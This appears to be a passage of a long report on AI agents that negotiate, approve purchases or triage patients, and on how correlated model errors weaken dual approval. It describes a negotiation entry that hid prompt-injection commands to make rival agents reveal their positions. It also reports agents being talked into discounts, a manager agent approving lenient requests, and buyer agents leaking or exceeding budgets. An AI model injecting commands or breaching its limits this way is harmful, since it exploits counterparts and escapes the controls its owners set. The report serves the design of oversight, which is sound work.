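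On hospital wards, the second check often isn't independent. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of those doses. In 92.5% of these cases, one nurse first shared information that could influence the other, and only 1% received an independent check. The researchers found no clear association between double-checking and errors on these doses. Errors were less common when nurses chose to do an optional check, but those nurses may have been more careful anyway. The study can't show that independent checks fail, because it observed only 36 among the doses that required a double check.

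Under Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act, an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system to identify people remotely, for example by their faces, may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. A second model would not satisfy this rule. EU or national law may lift it for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where applying it would be disproportionate. The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law has postponed it to 2 December 2027, as National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

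### Whether a second model can be the second approver

Where the law doesn't require human approvers, a second model costs little per request and avoids the lapses that boredom causes in people. The main difficulty is that language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied over 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

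*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. Under dual approval, one objection can block a request, so a lone dissenting model could be useful to a company that investigates every objection. However, the company would also have to investigate many objections to good requests.

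These percentages can't go into the formula, because they leave out how often two models are wrong on the same question. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation directly. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, and their errors had an average correlation (*ρ*) of 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the models were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. Kohli estimates that *n* judges are worth *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent votes, which gives 2.2 for these nine. More judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1/*ρ*, or about 2.6.

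The newest models are more accurate, but their remaining errors may overlap more. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. On one set of 400 pairs, each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. If two approvers each missed 8% of bad payments with that correlation, 4.8% of bad payments would get past both. If their misses were independent, 0.6% would.

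A weaker model might be the better second approver. Smaller open-weight models were wrong about 34% of the time, but the correlation between their errors and those of these leading models was only 0.07. With that correlation and miss rates of 8% and 34%, the formula gives a joint miss rate of 3.6%, lower than for two leading models. But a model that is wrong so often would probably also reject many good payments. These figures are only a rough guide, because the models were choosing the better of two responses, not approving payments.

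Choosing a second model from another company may help less than expected. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, found that judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. But Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different providers were about as correlated as models from the same provider.

*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) is the research closest to an approval decision. Li and Hai collected approve-or-reject votes from 28 models on factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer code and other material. Asking the same model several times, with some randomness in its answers, produced almost no improvement. For open-weight models from different families, the hidden scores assumed to lie behind the votes had a correlation of about 0.6. If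 two approvers each miss 20% of errors, this corresponds to a *ρ* of about 0.37, and about 10% of errors would get past both.

A person and a model might be expected to miss different things, and in Anthropic's test with planted commands they largely did. The paid testers blocked six of the commands that the automated checker let through. If the testers' misses had been independent of the checker's, they would have blocked about 16, so the correlation is only about 0.09. But independence adds little protection when one of the approvers hardly checks. Automation bias can also raise the correlation if the person sees the model's verdict first.

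### One agent supervising another

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an agent called Claudius that ran a small shop in the company's office. In the first phase it lost money, partly because employees talked it into discounts and free items. For the second phase, Anthropic added a manager agent, Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and was supposed to approve all financial decisions.

Discounts then fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. But Seymour Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop revenue, so the supervision would have looked successful only if discounts alone were counted. Anthropic suggests that the shop may have become profitable in spite of the manager. Anthropic had also upgraded the model, provided better tools and required Claudius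 to research prices and delivery times before quoting them, so the results don't isolate the manager's effect.

An employee proposed that the shop sign a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Neither agent objected, and they were ready to go ahead until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Anthropic attributes many of the agents' shared weaknesses to their use of the same underlying model, and suspects that training models to be helpful made them too accommodating in business. Claudius had no access to a payment system, so it had to go through a person before making any purchase.

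A second model can still help as an extra filter, particularly if it gets the supplier register and past invoices directly, without the first agent's arguments. It shouldn't replace a person at a commit point merely because it comes from another company. For comparing account numbers, the automatic check described earlier is safer than a model because a planted instruction can't change its result.

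Before relying on two approvers, a company can estimate how correlated their mistakes are by giving both the same planted errors. Suppose each misses 20 out of 100. If their misses were independent, both would miss about four of the same errors. If they both miss 12, the estimated correlation is 0.5. With 100 tests, the true joint miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 20%, which is still worse than the 4% the company might have assumed.

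## Procurement agents that negotiate but do not sign

The usual way to limit a procurement agent is to let it negotiate but have a person sign. However, by the time a contract reaches the signer, the agent's messages have settled most of its terms.

### One negotiation from brief to signature

Suppose the factory has a firm quotation of $18,900 for its two pumps. A second supplier offers the same pumps for $19,600, and the buyer asks an agent to bring that price down. The agent's brief might look like this:

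| Part of the brief | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Target price | $17,600 for both pumps, including tax and delivery |
| Walk-away price | $18,900 |
| Terms the agent may trade | Payment in 10 days instead of 30, which counts as a cost of $80; delivery up to two weeks late, at $150 a week |
| Terms the agent may not trade | Flow rate, two-year warranty, the supplier's liability for leaks |
| Information to keep private | The walk-away price, the other quotation, the date the old pumps are due to come out |
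| End point | A draft order for the purchasing manager |

The walk-away price is the most the factory will pay this supplier. Here it equals the other quotation, since the factory has no reason to pay more for the same pumps on the same terms. With a cost attached to each tradable term, the agent can compare offers that differ in more than price. At 8% interest, for example, paying $18,400 twenty days early costs the factory about $80.

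The negotiation could then run as follows:

1. The agent proposes $17,200. If it words this as a firm offer, the supplier can accept it and may have a contract at once, perhaps one that leaves out the warranty. The agent should describe the figure as a proposal for the purchasing manager to consider.
2. The supplier asks how much the factory has budgeted. An agent that tries to be helpful may simply answer, and the walk-away price is gone.
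3. The supplier comes down to $18,800. The agent offers payment in 10 days in return for a price of $18,400.
4. The supplier suggests $18,250 with delivery two weeks late. The agent declines, because the delay counts as $300 and the saving is only $150.
5. The supplier agrees to $18,400 and asks the agent to confirm, so that it can set the pumps aside. A reply of "confirmed" could bind the factory. The agent should answer that the purchasing manager will decide by Thursday.
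6. Software outside the model checks the draft order against the terms the agent may not trade.
7. The purchasing manager signs the order and the supplier accepts it, which is the commit point the factory intended.

The pumps cost $18,480 counting the early payment, which was $420 less than the alternative. A supplier who knew the walk-away price could have kept nearly all of that $420 by refusing to go much below it.

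An agent can also reveal its limit without stating it. Suppose it always moves halfway from its last offer to its walk-away price. Its first three offers are $17,200, $18,050 and $18,475. The steps between them are $850 and $425, so each step is half the one before, and the remaining steps add up to another $425. The supplier adds that to the last offer and gets $18,900, the agent's walk-away price.

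The safest remedy is to keep the walk-away price from the agent. The buyer could let the agent offer up to $18,300 and require it to request approval to go higher. Alternatively, a policy engine could hold the walk-away price and report only whether an offer is acceptable. But an agent under a supplier's influence could find the limit by querying the engine repeatedly. If the limit lies somewhere in a range of $3,200, five yes-or-no answers narrow it to a range of $100. The engine should therefore assess only offers the supplier has really made.

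### Experiments with an agent on each side

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents keep to a budget and keep it private. They collected the retail prices of 100 real products, from electronic devices to houses, and had GPT-4o estimate what each had cost the seller. Nine models then bargained over 50 of the products, with each model playing both buyer and seller against every model, including itself.

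The buyer's instructions set a budget, told it to reject anything dearer and told it not to reveal the budget unless necessary. The researchers repeated each negotiation with five budgets: 20% above the retail price, the retail price itself, halfway between retail and the seller's cost, the seller's cost, and 20% below that cost. At the lowest budget no sensible deal existed, so a good agent would walk away. These are the overall rates at which agents broke their limits:

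| Model | Bought above the budget | Sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

No buyer exceeded a budget set at or above the retail price, so the overall rates understate the problem for buyers with tight budgets. The model o3 got the largest discounts as a buyer but overspent several times as often as GPT-4o-mini. Some of the breaches may be measurement errors, because the researchers used GPT-4o to judge from the messages whether the parties had agreed, and at what price. A company whose agent negotiates by email has the same difficulty telling when it has a deal.

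A policy engine or a signer could catch a purchase above budget, but overpaying within the budget is harder to catch. When buyers had a budget 20% above the retail price, several models sometimes paid more than retail. In the transcripts Zhu and colleagues examined, this often happened after the seller asked about the budget. The buyer answered, the seller raised its price towards that figure, and the buyer accepted. The two DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini did not overpay in this way. For products with a published price, a simple check against that price would prevent this overpayment.

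Buyers with generous budgets also settled sooner. The average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller with the largest budgets than with the smallest. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that agents bargain less hard when they have more to spend. Part of the gap could arise because an agent with a low budget can only close at a low price. Still, the gap is a reason to give an agent a target for the specific deal rather than the purchasing department's whole spending limit.

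The choice of model affected sellers more than buyers. Zhu and colleagues used bargaining between two copies of DeepSeek-R1 as the baseline and compared the deals that every pairing completed. Buyers using weaker models paid 1% to 2% more than the baseline, while sellers using weaker models received 7% to 14% less. On the pumps, 2% would be about $370, close to the total the agent saved by negotiating.

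The other side can also cause leaks deliberately. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes about 120,000 negotiations between AI agents over a chair sale, a tenancy and a job. The agents all ran on GPT-4o-mini and followed instructions written by 253 people from more than 50 countries. The entry that claimed the most value for itself used prompt injection. It hid commands in its messages that made opposing agents reveal their bargaining positions, then pressed them whenever they offered worse terms than they had revealed. Its author reported working for a company that sells AI negotiation to large corporations.

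Other agents rated that entry in the bottom 4% as a negotiating partner. The entry with the best combined results made its agent prepare at length before the first message, working out priorities, price ranges and what the other side might want. It also included safeguards to keep those notes from the counterpart. It reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed.

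Agents instructed to be warm closed more deals but got less out of each one. A factory with a second quotation can walk away from a deal, so it would probably prefer a firmer agent, but a factory that depends on one supplier might not.

Developers have since replaced nearly all of these models, and current ones may well be better at keeping secrets and staying within budget. The experiments are more useful for identifying failures to test for than for estimating how often today's agents will fail.

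### Walmart's suppliers

Walmart's use of Pactum's software, the best-known commercial case, began with suppliers that nobody was negotiating with. In a June interview with Procurement Magazine (2026), Pactum argues that buyers lack the time to negotiate with most suppliers. It accepts that strategic suppliers and major contracts still need human judgement.

Walmart first tried the software in a three-month pilot with 89 suppliers. It hoped to reach deals with 20% of them and reached deals with 64%, according to a *Harvard Business Review* article cited on the blog of Packative, a packaging firm. Walmart then extended the system to more than 2,000 suppliers in the United States, Chile and South Africa. About 68% reached agreement, in 11 days on average, and Walmart saved about 3%. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* attributes the 3% to Pactum and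 reports that about three-quarters of suppliers preferred the chatbot to a person.

If the 3% covers only the suppliers that agreed, the saving across all those Walmart approached was nearer 2%. The saving is measured against keeping the old terms, so it doesn't show that the software bargains better than a human buyer would. Some of the gain came from paying suppliers later, which moves a cost from Walmart to them.

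These figures are old and come from chatbots that predate today's language-model agents. Procurement Magazine (2026) reported in July that Walmart was still using Pactum at scale to negotiate payment terms and price discounts. Pactum lists more than 50 large companies as clients and says one of them, Honeywell, has run over 2,500 autonomous negotiations, but these are the seller's own claims.

These figures don't show who signed. "Closed" could mean that a Walmart employee approved each agreement, or that the company approved a range of terms in advance and the software concluded any deal within it. If 68% of 2,000 suppliers agreed, about 1,360 contracts needed a signature, and reading them at ten minutes each would take one person about 227 hours. A company that wants the speed of automated bargaining will be tempted to approve the range and skip the reading. The agent is then executing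 within limits, regardless of whose name is on the contract.

### Small purchases without a signature

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is a detailed first-hand account of agents making small purchases without human approval, though the buyers were the company's own staff. In December 2025, 69 employees told Claude in short interviews what they would sell, what they wanted to buy and how they liked to bargain. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then listed items, haggled and closed deals in the office messaging system. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees brought in the goods and exchanged them.

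People were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. No spending limit would have caught the agents' mistakes. One agent bought its owner a snowboard he already had. Another, looking for a bike, said in its advertisement that it could spend up to $100. This did no obvious harm, since the seller asked for $75 and accepted $65, but a shrewder seller could have asked for more.

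Anthropic ran three more versions of the market without exchanging the goods. In two of them, it randomly assigned people to a strong model, Claude Opus 4.5, or a smaller one, Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got about $2.70 more when selling and paid about $2.50 less when buying, in a market where the median price was $12. One seller's broken bike sold to the same buyer for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku.

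The employees hardly noticed a difference between the two models, rating their deals as about equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 was the midpoint. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference to prices.

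The stakes were low, the participants were colleagues, and anyone could have returned an unwanted snowboard. Anthropic says in a footnote that the lack of human sign-off doesn't reflect how it thinks agents should operate in the real world. For a company, the comparable case is probably a repeat order from an approved supplier at list price, which involves little bargaining and where most mistakes are easy to undo.

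### Warrants and unauthorised commitments

Governments face the same problem under stricter rules. A US federal agency gives each contracting officer a written warrant that sets signing limits, and the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchasing, has long required agencies to make those limits available to the public. A supplier to the government can ask to see a warrant, unlike the pump supplier, who could not see the factory's internal table.

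Suppliers have good reason to ask whether an agent has authority to make a deal. A private company may have to honour a deal made with apparent authority, but the US government generally does not. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), a federal insurer's local representatives assured Idaho farmers that it would cover their reseeded wheat, although regulations excluded that crop. When the farmers claimed after a drought, the Supreme Court ruled against them because anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that its representative lacks authority. By contrast, Air Canada lost on rather similar facts when its chatbot gave the wrong answer about fares.

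An unauthorised commitment is an agreement that fails to bind the government solely because the person who made it lacked authority. An official with the power to ratify it can do so afterwards, but only if the government has received a benefit or is about to, a contracting officer could properly have made the same contract, the price is fair and reasonable, and money was available at the time. Until the agreement is ratified, a supplier that has delivered the goods might not be paid.

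If an agency's negotiating agent told a supplier to ship two pumps, the supplier would probably be in this position. The rule protects the taxpayer from an agent that exceeds its authority better than contract law protects the factory, but at the supplier's expense. An agent that wrote to a hundred suppliers could also leave the agency with a hundred ratification cases.

An official can make a purchase below the micro-purchase threshold without seeking competing quotations if the price looks reasonable. A new rule raised that threshold from $10,000 to $15,000 (Federal Register, 2025). It took effect on 1 October 2025, according to the government's *Table of effective dates for MPT and SAT*, with higher limits in special cases such as emergencies. An agency must still delegate the authority to make these purchases to an individual employee, so an AI agent that used an employee's purchase card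 would be using that employee's authority, much as Operator used a journalist's login.

US policy has also long treated awarding a contract as an inherently governmental function, so an agency may not hand it to a contractor. That policy was aimed at people working for outside firms and doesn't directly address software the agency runs itself. But using a vendor's agent to pick the winners would come close to what the policy prohibits, even if a contracting officer then signed the contract.

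The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses, and awarding contracts to companies is not among them. Brojka (2026), in *AI in Public Procurement in Albania*, thinks a procurement system could still come under the high-risk rules if it did one of the listed tasks, such as controlling access to essential services. The Act exempts some systems that only prepare work for a person to review. The provider of a tool that ranks bids might claim this exemption. It would then matter whether the reviewer really checked the ranking, as it mattered whether lenders really reviewed the German credit score.

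### What Diella decides

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as a minister. According to the Reuters report *Albania names AI bot as minister to oversee procurement, fight corruption* (The Express Tribune, 2025), Diella would manage and award all public tenders. If so, it would have the highest level of authority over a whole country's public contracts.

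The law gives a more modest picture. Albania amended its procurement law in 2024 to permit AI, and Brojka lists four uses. None of them is the award itself, though some could affect it:

| Permitted use | Effect on who wins |
|---|---|
| Drafting requests for proposals | A specification that suits only one bidder can settle the result before any bids arrive |
| Supporting digital auctions and dynamic purchasing | If a fixed formula picks the lowest price and nobody can depart from it, the formula decides |
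| Freezing and unfreezing tenders after complaints | Lifting a freeze lets a disputed award go ahead |
| Monitoring contracts | None, because the winner already has the contract |

Brojka describes the amendments as permissive and unspecific. They don't set out how officials should monitor a system or which institution is liable when it goes wrong. She expects the government to buy a system other than Diella for procurement, and she regards the prime minister's announcement as political communication. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* similarly notes that Albania will not delegate procurement exclusively to Diella.

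Accounts conflict on whether Diella already assesses public contracts. *Ministryně bez těla a bez emocí*, in the Czech weekly Respekt, says it does. But Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* quotes the economy minister as aiming to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of the following year. In 24 Orë's *Rama*, Rama says a procurement process run entirely by AI is complicated and the government is still working on it.

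Kokonozi (2026) reports in *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* that on 17 November 2026 the government announced a second system, Gjoni, to work alongside Diella on procurement. According to Albeu's *Rama për modelin e ri të prokurimeve*, the new purchasing model would use AI to analyse risks and prepare documents, and Diella would manage a virtual file on each business so that bidders need not collect paperwork. These tasks require little authority. In Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, Rama promises that losing bidders will be able to check every page of the process by hand.

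An AI system clearly decides a tender if its highest-ranked bidder gets the contract without further human action. If an official has to sign, whether the system decides depends, as with the German credit score, on how often and why the official departs from the ranking. None of these accounts of Diella gives such figures. Checking by hand is a safeguard only if a bidder can do it before the contract starts or can get an award reversed later.

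The hope behind Diella is that software takes no bribes, but people still write the tender criteria, choose the data and run the system, and a corrupt official could influence any of these steps. Brojka warns that a model trained on past tenders may learn to favour the firms that won them corruptly. 24 Orë's *OCCRP* relays a report by a network of investigative journalists that the agency behind Diella is under investigation over manipulated tenders. Separation of duties would require someone outside that agency to control the criteria and audit the results.

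### Price, new suppliers and disclosure

Both the factory and the US government sort purchases mainly by price, which is convenient because every order has one. But price is a poor guide to what an agent might get wrong. A maintenance contract at $400 a month looks small beside a $5,000 cap, but if the agent has accepted a three-year minimum term, the contract commits the factory to $14,400, more than the buyer may sign for. An agent might also get a lower price by agreeing that the supplier isn't liable for leaks, which would make the deal look better on the signer's screen. The US threshold rose by half because of inflation, which doesn't affect how often software makes mistakes.

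A company could instead let an agent conclude purchases only on the company's standard terms, with the total commitment under the cap, and have it send any changed clause to a person. This would also delay many harmless deals, but the delay is probably acceptable at first because the company can learn from the held deals which changes come up often enough to add to the permitted list.

A new supplier needs approval from someone other than the person who wants the goods. An agent that searches the web will find firms the factory has never used, and some may have written their pages to attract agents. Anthropic expects that competing for agents' attention could become a powerful tool. The agent can propose a supplier, but someone in accounts should confirm that the firm exists and check its bank details by calling a number that did not come from the agent or the supplier's message. Refusing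 all new suppliers would be simpler, but the factory would lose the competing quotation that gave it a walk-away price.

Suppliers should also know what the agent can agree to. Brojka notes that the AI Act's transparency duties include telling people they are talking to a chatbot, and her example is a chatbot for suppliers. That notice does not cover the more important fact that the agent cannot place an order, so the factory should state this in the first message and in every draft.

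Telling suppliers that a manager will review the deal may weaken the agent's bargaining position, because they may hold back their best price for the manager. If the manager routinely asks for another 2% off, suppliers will learn to add 2% beforehand. The manager could avoid this by approving or rejecting deals as they stand, and reopening one only if it falls outside the agent's brief.

### Whether the signer has a real choice

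The manager who receives the $18,400 order can refuse it, but refusing is hard because the supplier has spent time on the deal, the other quotation may have expired, and the old pumps are due to come out. If the agent delivers its draft an hour before the deadline, the manager has little practical choice but to sign. The factory can make refusal easier by requiring the agent to finish while the other quotation is still valid, and by showing the manager both offers side by side, along with each concession the agent made.

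Even a careful signer can't tell whether the agent could have got a better deal. The manager can check that $18,400 is below $18,900 and that the warranty is still included, but the draft order wouldn't show that a stronger agent might have got $18,000. The employees in Anthropic's market couldn't tell either, even though they knew the goods.

The factory's parent company could learn more by comparing many deals. Suppose its plants run 200 small negotiations a year and give 20, chosen at random, to human buyers. If savings typically vary by four percentage points from deal to deal, a difference of less than about two points between agents and human buyers would be hard to tell from chance. The company could notice an agent that overpays by a lot, but not the 1% to 2% that a weaker model cost buyers in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues.

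## Clinical triage agents that escalate but do not finalise

A purchase order can usually wait a day for a signature, but a patient may not be able to. Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. A clinic's triage agent asks about symptoms and proposes a level of urgency, and a clinician decides what happens next. Under-triage means underestimating the urgency, for example by telling someone with a heart attack to see a doctor next week. Over-triage means overestimating it, for example by sending someone with a cold to the emergency department.

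The commit point in triage is easy to miss because nobody signs anything. If an agent tells a patient they can wait until tomorrow and the patient stays at home, that advice has already changed the patient's care.

### When to hand over

Let *p* be the chance that a patient's condition is urgent. Let *C_under* be the cost of missing an urgent condition and *C_over* the cost of an unneeded referral. If the agent hands the patient over, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C_over*. If it doesn't, the expected cost is *p* × *C_under*. Handing over is therefore better when

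*p* × *C_under* > (1 − *p*) × *C_over*

which rearranges to

*p* > *C_over* / (*C_over* + *C_under*)

If a missed emergency is 50 times as bad as an unneeded referral, the agent should escalate when the probability of an emergency is above 1/51, or about 2%. At a ratio of 10 the threshold is about 9%, and at 1,000 it is about 0.1%. For patients at the 2% threshold, 50 out of 51 referrals will be unneeded, so a triage agent that follows this rule will over-triage many people.

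The agent should not refer everyone, though. Suppose 1,000 patients contact a clinic and ten have urgent conditions. In the table, an unneeded referral counts as one unit of harm and a missed emergency counts as 50.

| Policy | Missed emergencies | Unneeded referrals | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refer everyone | 0 | 990 | 990 |
| Refer no one | 10 | 0 | 500 |
| Refer nine of the ten urgent patients and 10% of the rest | 1 | 99 | 149 |

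Referring everyone is the worst policy here because only 1% of these patients are urgent, which is below the threshold. The agent is useful because it can distinguish urgent patients from non-urgent ones.

An unneeded referral also does more harm when the emergency department is full, because each extra patient delays others who may be seriously ill. If crowding doubles *C_over*, the threshold rises to nearly 4%.

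### Authority in one direction

Designers often let an agent raise a patient's urgency but not lower it or discharge the patient, because wrongly lowering the urgency may do 50 times as much harm as wrongly raising it, which leads to one unneeded referral. At that ratio, the agent would have to be more than 98% sure that the condition wasn't urgent to justify lowering the urgency.

Software outside the model can prevent a triage agent from lowering a patient's urgency level. The clinic's record system could accept a new level from the agent only if it is higher than the current one. Then, even if a relative plays down the symptoms, the agent can't move the patient down. This works only if the agent doesn't set the starting level, so a clinic might start every patient at "clinician today" and let only staff go lower.

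Suppose a nurse and an agent each miss 10% of emergencies, and the clinic always uses the more urgent of their two ratings. If their misses are independent, the clinic misses only 1% of emergencies. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, it misses 5.5%. Using the more urgent rating also increases unneeded referrals. If the nurse over-triages 10% of non-urgent patients and the agent 20%, together they over-triage 28%, again assuming independence.

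An agent that can only escalate patients can still delay others. In a waiting room with one doctor, moving a patient to the front moves back everyone who was ahead of them, so the nurse needs to see who has lost a place as well as who has gained one.

### How g-AMIE defers to a physician

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a research system that interviews patients by text. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe a restricted version, g-AMIE, in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*. It may question patients but may not give them individualised medical advice, which they define as a diagnosis for that patient or a recommendation for managing the patient's condition, such as a drug, test, referral or lifestyle change.

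A case passes through g-AMIE as follows:

1. A dialogue agent asks about symptoms, past illnesses, medicines and family history.
2. It forms a list of possible diagnoses, which the patient doesn't see, and asks questions that help to tell them apart.
3. It summarises what it has heard, invites corrections and questions, and explains that a physician will review the conversation.
4. Throughout, a guardrail agent checks each reply before the patient sees it. If the reply contains advice, the guardrail agent rewrites it, with at most three attempts per turn.
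5. Another agent writes a structured note and drafts a message telling the patient the likely diagnosis and next steps.
6. A physician reviews the case and decides what to send.

The guardrail agent exists because a model trained to be helpful may answer when worried patients ask what is wrong with them, even if it has been told not to give advice. But the guardrail agent is also a language model, with a definition and examples in its prompt, so it's less dependable than a policy engine with fixed rules. Fixed rules would be hard to write, because advice can take many forms.

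The note follows SOAP, a format doctors already use. It has a subjective part (what the patient reports), an objective part (measurements and test results), an assessment (the possible diagnoses) and a plan. Google designed the physician's screen, which it calls the clinician cockpit, with ten outpatient physicians. The screen shows the transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the proposed message on the right. The physician can edit the note and the message, then sends either that message or a standard one asking the patient to come for a follow-up consultation. The patient receives no diagnosis until the physician chooses, which puts g-AMIE on the rung of preparing for release.

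### The simulated trial

Vedadi and colleagues tested this arrangement on 60 invented cases. Actors played each patient three times in text chats: once with g-AMIE, once with a primary care physician early in independent practice, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians also could not give advice and had to write the same kind of note. More experienced physicians then reviewed every case without knowing who had interviewed the patient, and independent physicians rated the results.

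| Measure | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individualised advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Interviews that definitely contained such advice | 0% | 5% | 15% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Message sent, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Good overall quality after the review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

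Raters thought g-AMIE had given some advice in six of its 60 interviews, though none was a definite breach. In one, it suggested that a patient keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings. Only one rater judged each interview, and the boundary of what counts as advice is vague. When three raters labelled 1,309 turns from earlier conversations, they agreed on 80%.

The reviewing physicians sent nearly all of g-AMIE's messages, but this is weak evidence that the messages were right, because the independent raters considered the final decision appropriate in only half of the cases. In 43.3% they thought the physician should have edited the message differently, and in 6.7% they thought there wasn't enough information to send one. The other two groups made appropriate decisions in only 40% and 28% of cases.

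The edits did not clearly help either. Physicians saw a clinically significant reason to change about 40% of the sections they reviewed, yet their edits improved g-AMIE's list of diagnoses in only 6.7% of cases and made it worse in 21.7%. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that the physicians and the raters may have had different settings in mind, and that regression towards the mean could explain part of the decline, since g-AMIE's lists were already strong. Some useful edits may also be hard to score. Physicians often added a test, raised the level of care or removed a false detail. In one case, g-AMIE's note overlooked pain in the upper right abdomen, which made an inflamed gallbladder seem less likely. A physician could have found that error only by checking the transcript.

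Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 60% as long as physicians in an earlier study needed for a full consultation by text. However, the notes were long, and physicians interviewed afterwards found the work mentally demanding. They also wanted more ways to escalate a case or contact the patient directly.

The comparison with clinicians is unfair in some respects. Stutz and Harris (2025), in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*, point out that Google designed the workflow around an AI system and that the clinicians had no training in it. Physicians normally test a diagnosis as they talk and aren't used to withholding advice. Stutz and Harris think the study probably underestimates clinicians significantly. The patients were actors, and the cases had known answers. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study and employed everyone who wrote the paper.

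The ban on advice could also conflict with the escalation rule. Telling a patient with chest pain to go to an emergency department is a referral, so the ban, read literally, would stop g-AMIE from saying it. This harms nobody in a simulation, but a real patient might wait hours for the physician's review, so a deployed version would need an explicit exception for emergencies.

### AMIE with real patients

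Google next tried AMIE with real patients under much closer supervision. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 adults who chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment at a Boston primary care practice. The study ran from April to November 2025. AMIE used Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first 50 conversations, then switched to Gemini 2.5 Flash because the system had become slow.

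This version had wider authority than g-AMIE. It told patients about possible diagnoses, worded tentatively as topics to discuss with their doctor. The doctor received the transcript and a summary before the appointment. AMIE also drafted a management plan, but the researchers kept it from both the patient and the doctor.

A separate physician supervised each conversation live through a shared screen. The supervisor had to stop the chat if the patient or someone else was at immediate risk of harm, if the chat caused significant distress, if the supervisor saw potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. No supervisor had to stop a conversation, but supervisors stepped in with remarks three times. One asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another explained when the patient should seek emergency care, and the last corrected AMIE after it described a past operation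 as upcoming.

Two of those three remarks concerned triage, which the study could barely test. Clinic staff had already screened out anyone who needed emergency care, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints. None of the patients went on to emergency care, so Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that AMIE's ability to handle such cases with real patients remains unstudied. Even among the patients included, zero stops in 100 conversations is consistent with a true stop rate of up to about 3%.

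AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first choice matched it in 56%. Some of that agreement may be circular, because in 52 of the 98 cases analysed no test confirmed the final diagnosis, and the doctor who made it may have read AMIE's suggestions first. Blinded raters found no significant difference in safety or appropriateness between AMIE's plans and the doctors', but they rated the doctors' plans as more practical and cost-effective. Unlike AMIE, the doctors could examine the patient and read the medical record.

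In Google's own summary, *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) state that the study can't support quantitative claims about how well AMIE works compared with usual care, because it had no control group. The study also can't show any saving in physicians' time, since one physician watched the whole chat and another then saw the patient.

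A minor finding of the same study was that AMIE's confidence rose during a conversation whether or not its diagnoses were right, and did not predict its accuracy. A clinic therefore shouldn't put a model's own estimate of *p* into the escalation formula without checking it against outcomes. The clinic can partly avoid the problem by listing symptoms that trigger a handover however low the model's estimate is, such as chest pain with breathlessness.

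### Chatbots that patients use on their own

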